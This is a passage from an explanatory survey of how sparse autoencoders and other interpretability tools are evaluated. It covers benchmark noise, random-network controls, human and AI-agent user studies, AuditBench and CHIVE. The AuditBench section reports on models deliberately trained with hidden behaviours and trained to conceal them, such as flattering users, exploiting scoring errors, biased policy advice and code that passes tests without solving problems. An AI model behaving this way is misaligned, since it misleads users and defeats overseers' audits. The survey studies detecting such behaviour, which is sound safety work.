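An interpretability score might be a poor guide to usefulness because it is too noisy to compare SAEs reliably, or because it is repeatable but measures something that doesn't help anyone use them. More testing would fix only the first problem. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that noise is larger than the differences between similar SAEs, and that some repeatable scores barely distinguish a trained language model from a random one.

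Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the measures in SAEBench, which Chanin had helped to develop. One is a newer version of sparse probing that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets instead of the original five. Two others did worst:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) scores how far switching off a few features stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue.
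- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) scores how much more switching off one category's features harms detection of that category than of similar ones.

### Running the same test twice

Most of the measures involve random choices, such as which 1,000 features to describe. Chanin ran each measure five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with different random choices each time, so any variation in a measure's scores was noise.

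| Measure | Average score | Variation between runs | Smallest trustworthy difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL (disentanglement) | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, five datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features off | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features off | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
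| TPP, 50 features off | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The variation is the standard deviation $s$ as a percentage of the average. The last column applies to two SAEs that a researcher has tested once each. Their scores must differ by at least

$$|\Delta|^{*} = t\,s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

to be significant at the 5% level. The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because both scores are noisy, and $t$ is 2.78 because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

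TPP is close to useless at some settings. With 20 features switched off, the SAE's average score was 0.045, but by the same formula, two SAEs would have to differ by 0.063 for the difference to be distinguishable from noise. Running the test five times per SAE would lower the threshold for SCR with 500 features switched off from 0.086 to about 0.03.

The automated interpretability score was much steadier, and part of its small variation came from the choice of features. When Chanin used the same 1,000 features in every run, the standard deviation fell from 0.004 to 0.002.

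### Scores that get worse with training

Training should improve an SAE, so a good measure should rise as training continues. Chanin trained four SAEs, two with the Matryoshka design and two with the simpler BatchTopK design, and tested each at 28 checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training). Scores for reconstruction, both versions of sparse probing, RAVEL disentanglement and automated interpretability all improved.

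During training, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, however many features Chanin switched off, and for both Matryoshka SAEs with 50 or more off. TPP rose for all four SAEs with up to 10 features off but fell for all four with 50 or more off. Someone relying on either score at a setting where it fell would stop training early.

SCR may fall as training continues because the SAE splits a concept among more features, as Karvonen and colleagues suspect happens in larger SAEs. In that case the lower score would be accurate. To test whether it is, researchers need SAEs whose quality they already know.

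### Testing SAEs on known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but researchers can make artificial activations from features they have chosen. Chanin used 16,384 features, each a random direction. Every activation is the sum of a few of these features. Some features can be active only when a broader feature is active.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations and measured how closely their feature directions matched the true ones. The table shows how well SCR and TPP predicted the match, using Spearman's correlation, which, like tau, compares rankings on a scale from −1 to 1.

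| Features switched off | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

When 500 features were turned off, better SAEs got lower SCR scores, so the fall in SCR during training probably does reflect a fault in the measure. SCR was more reliable with 10 features off, but a perfect SAE that Chanin built directly from the true features still scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The correlation between SCR and SAE quality also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin varied the artificial data, though each variation had only five trained SAEs.

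It is unclear what TPP measures, because it predicted quality better when Chanin tested it on features too rare for the SAEs to learn. Chanin advises against using either measure. Matryoshka SAEs did best in SAEBench on five measures, including these two, so the remaining evidence for that design comes from sparse probing, RAVEL and absorption, which Chanin did not audit.

Sparse probing scores had correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with true quality for concepts that the SAEs could at least partly represent. But the scores hit a ceiling on the easiest tasks, where nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 with 16 features per classifier, even though the average match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not check RAVEL or automated interpretability this way, because artificial activations have no language model to edit and no text to describe.

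Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used artificial data to test reconstruction. They made 3,200 features, some much more common than others, and trained four SAE designs. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three found only 7 to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%.

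Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure in Chanin's audit, but in this test with artificial features, SAEs that reconstructed almost equally well differed about fivefold in how many features they found. The artificial features were simpler than real ones because each occurred independently of the others. Korznikov and colleagues found no sign that TopK had the same advantage on a real language model.

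### Choosing between similar SAEs

SAE developers mostly make small changes to an existing design, so they need scores that can separate close variants. Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka design that differed in one setting, three times each with different random seeds (the numbers that determine random choices such as the starting weights). The variation in each score then had three sources: the version, the seed and the checkpoint. The share due to the version is

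$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{version}}}{V_{\text{version}}+V_{\text{seed}}+V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

where each $V$ is a variance. In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 less than once in 1,000 trials.

Chanin counted each setting of a measure as a separate score, and only seven of the 34 scores passed that threshold. Four were basic scores that Chanin groups under reconstruction, although one of them, the fraction of features that are ever active, doesn't measure reconstruction. The others were RAVEL disentanglement and two settings of the newer sparse probing. Automated interpretability, at 0.16, showed only weak evidence of a difference between the versions.

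Different measures also ranked the SAEs differently. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs in the first training experiment and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Even within sparse probing, the rankings with one feature and with ten had a correlation of −0.4. Correlations based on four SAEs are very rough, but one would expect a drop for similar SAEs, since small errors easily reorder SAEs with similar scores.

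The four versions may also be equally good for most purposes, in which case a measure should give them similar scores. Chanin's results can't rule this out. Either way, a developer who trains each version once and picks the one with the highest score is mostly choosing by chance.

Some of the variation between seeds reflects real differences between SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026), two SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared just 30% of their features. One may really be better than the other, even though they have the same design. To compare two designs, developers therefore need to train several SAEs of each, much as search researchers need to test two systems on many topics.

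These figures help explain why automated interpretability predicted steering so weakly in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Among Chanin's very different SAEs, the score varied 1.8 times as much between SAEs as between checkpoints of the same SAE. That implies a reliability of about 1.8²/(1.8² + 1) = 0.76, which would lower a correlation by only about 13% under the attenuation formula. Among the similar SAEs, reliability was about 0.16, which would lower a correlation by about 60%.

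Wang and colleagues' 90 SAEs differed widely in design, sparsity and language model, so noise in the interpretability score probably explains little of its weak link to steering performance. This estimate is rough because each group had only four SAEs and noise in the steering scores would also weaken the link. But it suggests that the score mostly measures something other than what makes an SAE good for steering.

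### What does a random network score?

A null control tests what a score measures by removing the thing the score is supposed to detect and checking whether the score falls. Interpretability researchers took this method from work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's answer.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones and compared the saliency maps before and after. A map that stays the same can't help anyone debug what the classifier has learned. A 2024 review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, also describes a second test with shuffled training labels. It reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM had done well on other measures but didn't depend on the model's weights or training data.

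*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the images. The researchers built images with several objects, only one of which mattered for the task. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these images for the trained model and gave a visibly different map for the random one. A method can therefore fail a null control because the test data leave little room for its maps to differ.

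Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the method to SAEs, in work published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They used models from the Pythia family of transformers (the type of network behind most language models), with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Each SAE learned from one of five sources:

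- the ordinary trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or part of a word
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding

One study compared SAEs from trained language models with SAEs from random versions of the same models. It scored 100 features from each SAE for automated interpretability by having a language model judge highlighted words instead of whole passages. In the largest model tested, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while scores for the noise inputs were close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. Reconstruction scores were broadly similar for trained and random models.

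A high average interpretability score is therefore not evidence that the SAE has found anything the model learned. The score still carries some information, because it fell when the same word no longer had a consistent representation.

That fall suggests that the score picks up features that respond to single words. Even a random network turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. One feature from an untrained model was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or shoes. Features like this are easy to describe and require no understanding of language.

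Heap and colleagues measured how narrowly each feature responded, using the entropy of its activity:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on word or word part $t$. A feature that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0. One that is equally active on four words has an entropy of 2, using base-2 logarithms.

Entropy separated the trained model from the random ones, which the interpretability score had not done. It rose in the trained model's later layers and was generally lower in the random models. Entropy alone doesn't measure quality, since the noise inputs also gave consistently high entropy. The informative features are active on many different words and still match their descriptions. Heap and colleagues found such features in the trained model but not in the random ones.

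They conclude only that average scores can't show whether SAEs learn anything from training, not that SAEs learn nothing. They tested one model family and used the same language model to write and check the descriptions.

One researcher made a similar point in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, arguing that single-word features explain the result because "active on this word" is the easiest kind of description to test. The researcher also cited a 2023 Anthropic experiment in which a small random model produced many single-word features too. The Anthropic researchers could make little sense of the other features and concluded that training creates richer structure.

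This reply is a better defense of SAEs than of the score. If single-word features make random models look interpretable, they can also raise the average score for trained models. Reporting the scores for these features separately would be a simple improvement.

### SAEs with random parts

Another control keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the SAE. The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the decoder gives the direction it adds to the activations. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE so that each feature had another feature's direction. The RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29 and the SCR score from 0.21 to zero, but the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.79 and the sparse probing score hardly changed.

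Automated interpretability scores therefore depend only on the encoder, while steering uses the decoder's direction. In the shuffled SAE, steering with the cake feature might make the model talk about contracts instead, but the shuffling would not change the interpretability score. This is probably one reason why the score predicts steering so poorly.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with one half fixed at random values, so that the other half had to learn to work with it. They also tried a milder restriction, a "soft-frozen" decoder, in which directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (an angle of about 37 degrees). These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B:

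| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any of the soft-frozen SAE's 73,728 directions could reach a given true feature is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. They conclude that good scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

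That calculation makes the soft-frozen SAE seem more random than it is. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the decoder can still learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues' results with a minimum similarity of 0.95 are better evidence for their conclusion, because that limit leaves much less room for learning. The RAVEL score fell only to 0.68 and the sparse probing score to 0.64.

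The match between 0.87 and 0.90 is weaker evidence because the encoder could still learn, and Chanin's shuffled SAE shows that automated interpretability tests only the encoder. Freezing the encoder is a stricter control. Only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 in that case, so automated interpretability does detect a large loss of learning in the encoder.

Fully trained SAEs also usually did better than the frozen ones. Across three layers in two language models, their advantage was statistically significant in all 30 reconstruction comparisons, 21 of 30 for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With only three random seeds per comparison, the remaining differences may have been too small to detect. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

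The controls show that neither zero nor chance is the right baseline for these scores. In Chanin's tests, an entirely random SAE scored 0.69 on automated interpretability and 0.74 on sparse probing, while the trained SAE scored 0.79 and 0.86. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three partly frozen versions and report the gap on each measure. A large gap would show that the new SAE had learned something the partly frozen versions could not, but it would not show that anyone could use the SAE to find a fault in a model.

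## Do interpretability tools help the people and AI agents who use them?

The most direct way to test a tool is to give it to some investigators but not others and compare their results. In such tests with people, explanations of a model's behaviour have usually helped a little or not at all. Tests with AI agents now cover many more cases. In one large benchmark, agents gained most from tools that do not access the model's internals. In a test on naturally occurring behaviours, three tools that read activations did not help.

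### What people gain from explanations

An early warning came from research on topic models, programs that sort the words in documents into themes. Researchers usually scored these models by how well they predicted the words of unseen documents. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether the models with better scores also found themes that people could recognise. Eight people looked at a topic's five most probable words, mixed with one that didn't belong, and tried to spot the intruder. "Apple" is easy to spot among dog, cat, horse, pig and cow, but people have to guess when a topic makes no sense to them.

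"Reading Tea Leaves: How Humans Interpret Topic Models" compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper articles and Wikipedia. In one test, people saw a topic's main words plus an "intruder" from elsewhere, and tried to pick out the intruder. The kind of model that usually predicted unseen documents best did worst with people. Even a model that did better with people produced some odd topics. One consisted of committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis, and seven of the eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder, though the model had put it there.

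*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. Thirty-two students predicted a model's outputs for film reviews or for records used to guess people's incomes, then saw explanations and predicted again. No explanation covered the exact cases the students had to predict, so the explanations couldn't give away the answers.

Only two of 20 comparisons showed a clear gain. LIME, a method that lists the features with the most influence on a prediction, raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income records (95% interval 2 to 20). A method that compares each case with similar known ones raised accuracy by 10 points (1 to 18) when students predicted the effect of an edit. With 20 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance. But most intervals extended at least 8 points on either side of the estimate, so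 the experiment could easily have missed real benefits. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped.

Predicting a model's output is itself a proxy for what people want to do with an explanation. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared such prediction tasks with tasks in which people made decisions with an AI's help. Results on the prediction tasks did not hold for the decision tasks. People's opinions of the explanations also poorly predicted how well they decided.

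These experiments compared explanation methods that differed in many ways at once. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied only how correct the explanation was. Its 200 participants saw jagged curves and predicted whether an AI would assign each one to class A or B. The answer depended on whether one short stretch of the curve was a peak or a valley. A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve the AI supposedly used, and the researchers shifted it to overlap the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

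| Correctness of the heatmap | Accuracy of people's predictions | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. Raising correctness from 55% to 70% made almost no difference to people, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a gain of 10 points or more. Raising it from 70% to 85% did help, but the result for the last step was inconclusive. Allan and colleagues had similarly found that better search results did not make people more productive over much of the quality range. A real improvement in a correctness score may therefore make no difference to the people who use the explanations.

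Explanations also help only if they tell people something they don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which an AI helped people judge texts. It found that explanations reliably helped people detect deception, but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative, a task where the explanations contained little information that people lacked.

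In some recent studies, people have used interpretability tools for language models. *ConceptViz* (2025) had 12 computer science students evaluate how usable a program for exploring SAE features was and how well its parts helped them understand the features. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants spent 30 minutes of a two-hour session using SAE features to explore a news classifier and its errors. *PatchLens* (2026) has a design better suited to measuring usefulness, because it randomly assigned beginners to one of two interactive tools and then tested how well they understood language models. This kind of comparison can show which tool teaches more, but not how much either tool helps compared with having none.

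### Can an AI agent stand in for a person?

Many recent tests replace people with language models, which can repeat a task thousands of times. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test in which language models can fairly easily take people's place. The test, called counterfactual simulatability, measures whether an explanation of a model's answer helps someone predict its answers to related questions.

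For example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The score is the share of related questions for which the reader's inference matches the model's answer:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct inferences}}{\text{questions the explanation lets the reader answer}}$$

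This score did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on factual questions nearly as well as the annotators agreed with one another (0.49 versus 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement), which suggested that GPT-4 could replace them.

But a later comparison found that people and language models gained very different amounts from explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers with and without its explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain that could easily be chance with 700 questions. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. On a similar task with explanations from three models, strong language models gained about 15 percentage points in accuracy and weak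 ones about 30. On the questions that people had answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

The two studies gave people different tasks, which may explain why their results disagree. Chen and colleagues told annotators to work out what the explanation implied, while Hong and Roth asked people what the model would say. People in Hong and Roth's study could ignore the explanation and rely on their own guess.

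Language models can often predict another model's outputs without seeing an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), they did so more than 70% of the time on several datasets, given only the task description and the category names. An agent's high score with an explanation therefore means little unless it is compared with the agent's score without one. Even then, the comparison shows how much the explanation helps an agent, and it may help a person much less.

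### From human teams to 56 planted behaviours

Auditing games, in which investigators look for a planted behaviour, test tools on a task closer to real safety work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues asked four human teams to find a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it.

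The result suggests that access matters. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which kind of access helped or how much interpretability tools contributed. Only one team had restricted access, and it might have failed even with the same access as the others.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor so that they could repeat the auditing game many times. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours included flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passed its tests without solving the problem.

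The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it made ten guesses about the behaviour, and a language model checked whether any of them was right. The benchmark includes more than 11,000 investigations, with 16 runs for each model and configuration. A tool's uplift is the agent's success rate with the tool minus its success rate with chat alone.

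| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in which the model continues a piece of text outside a conversation, with scaffolding | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message, with scaffolding | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in which the agent writes the start of the model's reply, with scaffolding | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
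| Summaries of test conversations held by Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

(These figures come from a repeat of the experiments after Sheshadri and colleagues found and corrected an error in some of the models' training data.)

Scaffolding here means that a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results. The three tools helped the agent only with this scaffolding.

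Part of the benefit may have come from seeing more of the model's behaviour. Tool outputs did not count towards the agent's 25,000 tokens, so an agent with a scaffolded tool could read 100 extra responses after a single request. Järvelin's objection to search scores also applies, because a success rate doesn't show how much work went into the success. Comparing the tools with the same number of ordinary chat responses would show how much the special techniques matter.

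The other tools, which Sheshadri and colleagues call white-box tools, read or change the model's activations. They included SAEs, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which translates activations halfway through the model into predicted words. Activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, were among the best white-box tools. They beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours, and so did steering the model towards the kind of reply that prefilling produces. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any group of models.

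SAEs did help in some cases. One model was sceptical about regulating AI, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAEs. SAE features related to AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. However, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with scaffolded text completion.

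The example is also relevant to the argument that SAEs are most useful when people don't know what to look for. SAEs did lead to the right idea, but other tools led to it more often. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on another task of this kind, where the goal was to find unexpected differences in behaviour between two models. A method in which a language model described the differences did about as well as one based on SAEs.

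### How the models' training changed the results

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They also gave each model either a milder or a stronger form of training against admitting the behaviour. That makes four groups of 14 models, and the value of white-box tools varied between them:

| Source of the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Average uplift from white-box tools |
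|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point either way |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The success rate of the best tool, scaffolded text completion, varied just as much between groups of models. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies that it succeeded in only about 31% of runs on the models trained on conversations.

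The models made with conversations and the stronger training were the hardest to audit. The average success rate on them was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Someone who had tested only the easiest group would have concluded that white-box tools help. The researchers had also tuned their tools on 12 models with the milder training, which may have made the tools better suited to such models.

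AuditBench gives good evidence that a tool's usefulness depends on the model. However, its overall ranking of tools depends on giving the four groups of models equal weight, and no one knows which group most resembles a model that developed a fault during ordinary training.

### Why good evidence did not always help

Running the agent was too expensive to repeat after every change to a tool, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed two cheaper tests. In the first, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a fixed batch of the tool's outputs in a single prompt and made ten guesses about the behaviour. In the second, a stronger model that already knew the behaviour judged separately whether each output would point an auditor towards it. The score on the second test was the share of audited models for which at least 10% of the outputs met that standard.

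These tests are proxy metrics for a tool's usefulness to an agent, but they were unreliable. Some tools that did well on them did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often failed to use a tool. As a quick test of text completion, the researchers had each model continue the word "Dear" 50 times. Agents had to choose to use the tool, and in two thirds of the runs they never did. The scaffolded version reliably revealed some behaviours in models trained on documents, but agents with the ordinary version succeeded on those behaviours only about 15% of the time. They also used prefilling badly, often starting the model's reply with words it would probably have written anyway.

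Tools could also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions as agents with chat alone, and half of them spent their questions on ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. The summaries helped agents find excessive deference to users (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone) but made them worse at finding a model's concern for animal welfare (37 runs, compared with 60). Steering towards honesty was worse, because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated the false confessions.

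The third reason is that agents had trouble forming the right hypothesis from the evidence. In a model that cheated on coding tests, the SAE showed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions. That was a good clue, but agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. This was the hidden behaviour, but agents mistook it for flattery.

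The third problem also explains why the test with a knowledgeable judge can be too optimistic. A judge who already knows that a model cheats on tests will see at once why features about programming competitions matter, but an auditor who doesn't know this has to notice them among many other features and come up with cheating as the explanation.

AuditBench's agents failed to exploit good evidence, so useful tools looked worse than they could be. The opposite happened in search experiments, where Smith and Kantor's searchers made a bad system look better than it was by working harder when their results were poor. In both cases, the user's behaviour weakens the relationship between a tool's score and what people or agents achieve with it.

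Searchers also had the advantage of already knowing how to use a ranked list of results. Few auditors, human or AI, have comparable experience with lists of SAE features. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, and they used Claude Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even then. A stronger agent might therefore benefit from a tool that gave no uplift in AuditBench, or it might find more through chat alone and need the tool less.

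### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested tools on behaviours that arose without anyone planting them. Their program, CHIVE, finds these behaviours and explains them in four steps:

1. It gives a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
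2. Another language model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. An agent looks for the cause by editing the prompt, collecting new responses and measuring how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misread a short function, randomNum, because of its parameter names, "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma wrongly gave the function's highest output as about equal to "max". When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses contained this mistake.

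Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction test. A second agent, the predictor, reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that a given edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15.

Some predictors saw only the conversation. Others could also make up to five requests to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations: an activation oracle, an SAE with written descriptions of its features, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary sentences. The table shows AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

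| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the three predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini significantly worse. The result held for a second target model, different limits on the number of tool requests, and a target model that reasons before it answers. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, but the tools still didn't help.

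The tools did change the predictors' answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gain nearly offset the loss.

In two cases from earlier runs, the autoencoder's descriptions helped the predictor once and misled it once. In the helpful case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The predictor estimated the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt said that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions gave no sign that Gemma represented MiniLM's limitation, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

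In the other case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The autoencoder described Gemma as thinking of famous streamers, and xQc is one. Based on this description, the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference, and lowered its estimate of the effect from 0.56 to 0.32. But with the default changed, Gemma no longer looked up "xqc".

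The tools' output rarely included the causal information the predictor needed. Karvonen and colleagues searched the autoencoder's descriptions for a statement that the feature in question caused the behaviour, and found one for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues were common, but the conversation already contained nearly all of the same information, and adding the clues to the predictor's predictions raised AUROC by only 0.001. An explanation that repeats what its user can already see has little value, as in the reanalysed experiment on positive and negative texts.

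Karvonen and colleagues contrast these results with auditing games, where they say the same kinds of tools have clearly helped. AuditBench supports this for activation oracles on some models, but not for SAEs. Planted behaviours may also be easier to detect because they can leave unusual traces in a model's activations.

### Is a test still useful if its task is not?

Nobody needs an interpretability tool to do CHIVE's prediction task, because anyone who can send prompts to the model can make the edit and see what happens. The task is therefore a proxy too, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge.

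CHIVE tests interpretability tools on questions about why a model did something unusual, where the answers can be checked. These questions are similar in form to ones that researchers can't check by experiment, such as whether a model behaved well because it had privately recognised a test. Developers already use interpretability tools on such uncheckable questions, but nobody knows how far to trust the answers. CHIVE argues that if a tool fails on the checkable questions, that is a bad sign for the harder ones.

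The argument depends on how similar the two kinds of question are. In CHIVE, the cause is something in the prompt, and the predictor does fairly well just by reading the conversation. When a model has recognised a test without mentioning it, the conversation may contain much less evidence, which leaves more for a tool to add. Researchers could examine this by measuring uplift on the claims that predictors were most uncertain about when they had only the conversation. Until someone shows that a tool's results on CHIVE correlate with its results on harder questions, the case for the proxy is plausible but untested.

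The test also excludes steering and similar methods, which some researchers consider the most useful part of interpretability. The predictor may read activations but not change them, because an agent that could change them would come close to running the experiment it is supposed to predict. No one knows the highest score a predictor could achieve under this rule. Karvonen and colleagues trained a small model on tens of thousands of these claims about its own behaviour, and it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 with the conversation alone. That could mean that predictors are already near the limit, or that both models lack the same information.

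Another objection is that CHIVE tests whether interpretability tools help choose between explanations, when the tools are meant for suggesting them. Karvonen and colleagues reply that language models can often suggest the explanation without a tool. They took four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had helped researchers explain a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. The published explanation was among the first three in at least 60% of attempts for every case and model.

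Four cases are a small sample, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have influenced what they included. The models were also given a description of the behaviour, whereas an auditor in AuditBench has to discover it first. Karvonen and colleagues accept that suggesting what a model's hidden behaviour might be is a separate use for these tools. Their reply is strongest when the behaviour is already known and an investigator needs help choosing between several explanations that seem likely. None of the three tools provided that help.

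## Can a benchmark favour the methods that helped to build it?

A benchmark can favour the methods that helped to build it, because those methods influence what counts as a right answer. In search, the first systems tested on a collection determine which documents assessors look at, so a later system may get no credit for good documents that the earlier ones missed. AuditBench hints at a related problem in interpretability. Tools that helped agents audit some of its models did not help with others that researchers had trained differently to show the same behaviour.

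### How pooling works

TREC's 1999 collection, known as TREC-8, has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics. Judging every document for every topic would take 26 million decisions, so the organisers used pooling:

1. Each participating system returns a ranked list of documents for a topic.
2. The organisers take the top 100 documents from a selection of these lists and merge them into one pool without duplicates.
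3. An assessor judges every document in the pool.
4. Any document outside the pool counts as irrelevant.

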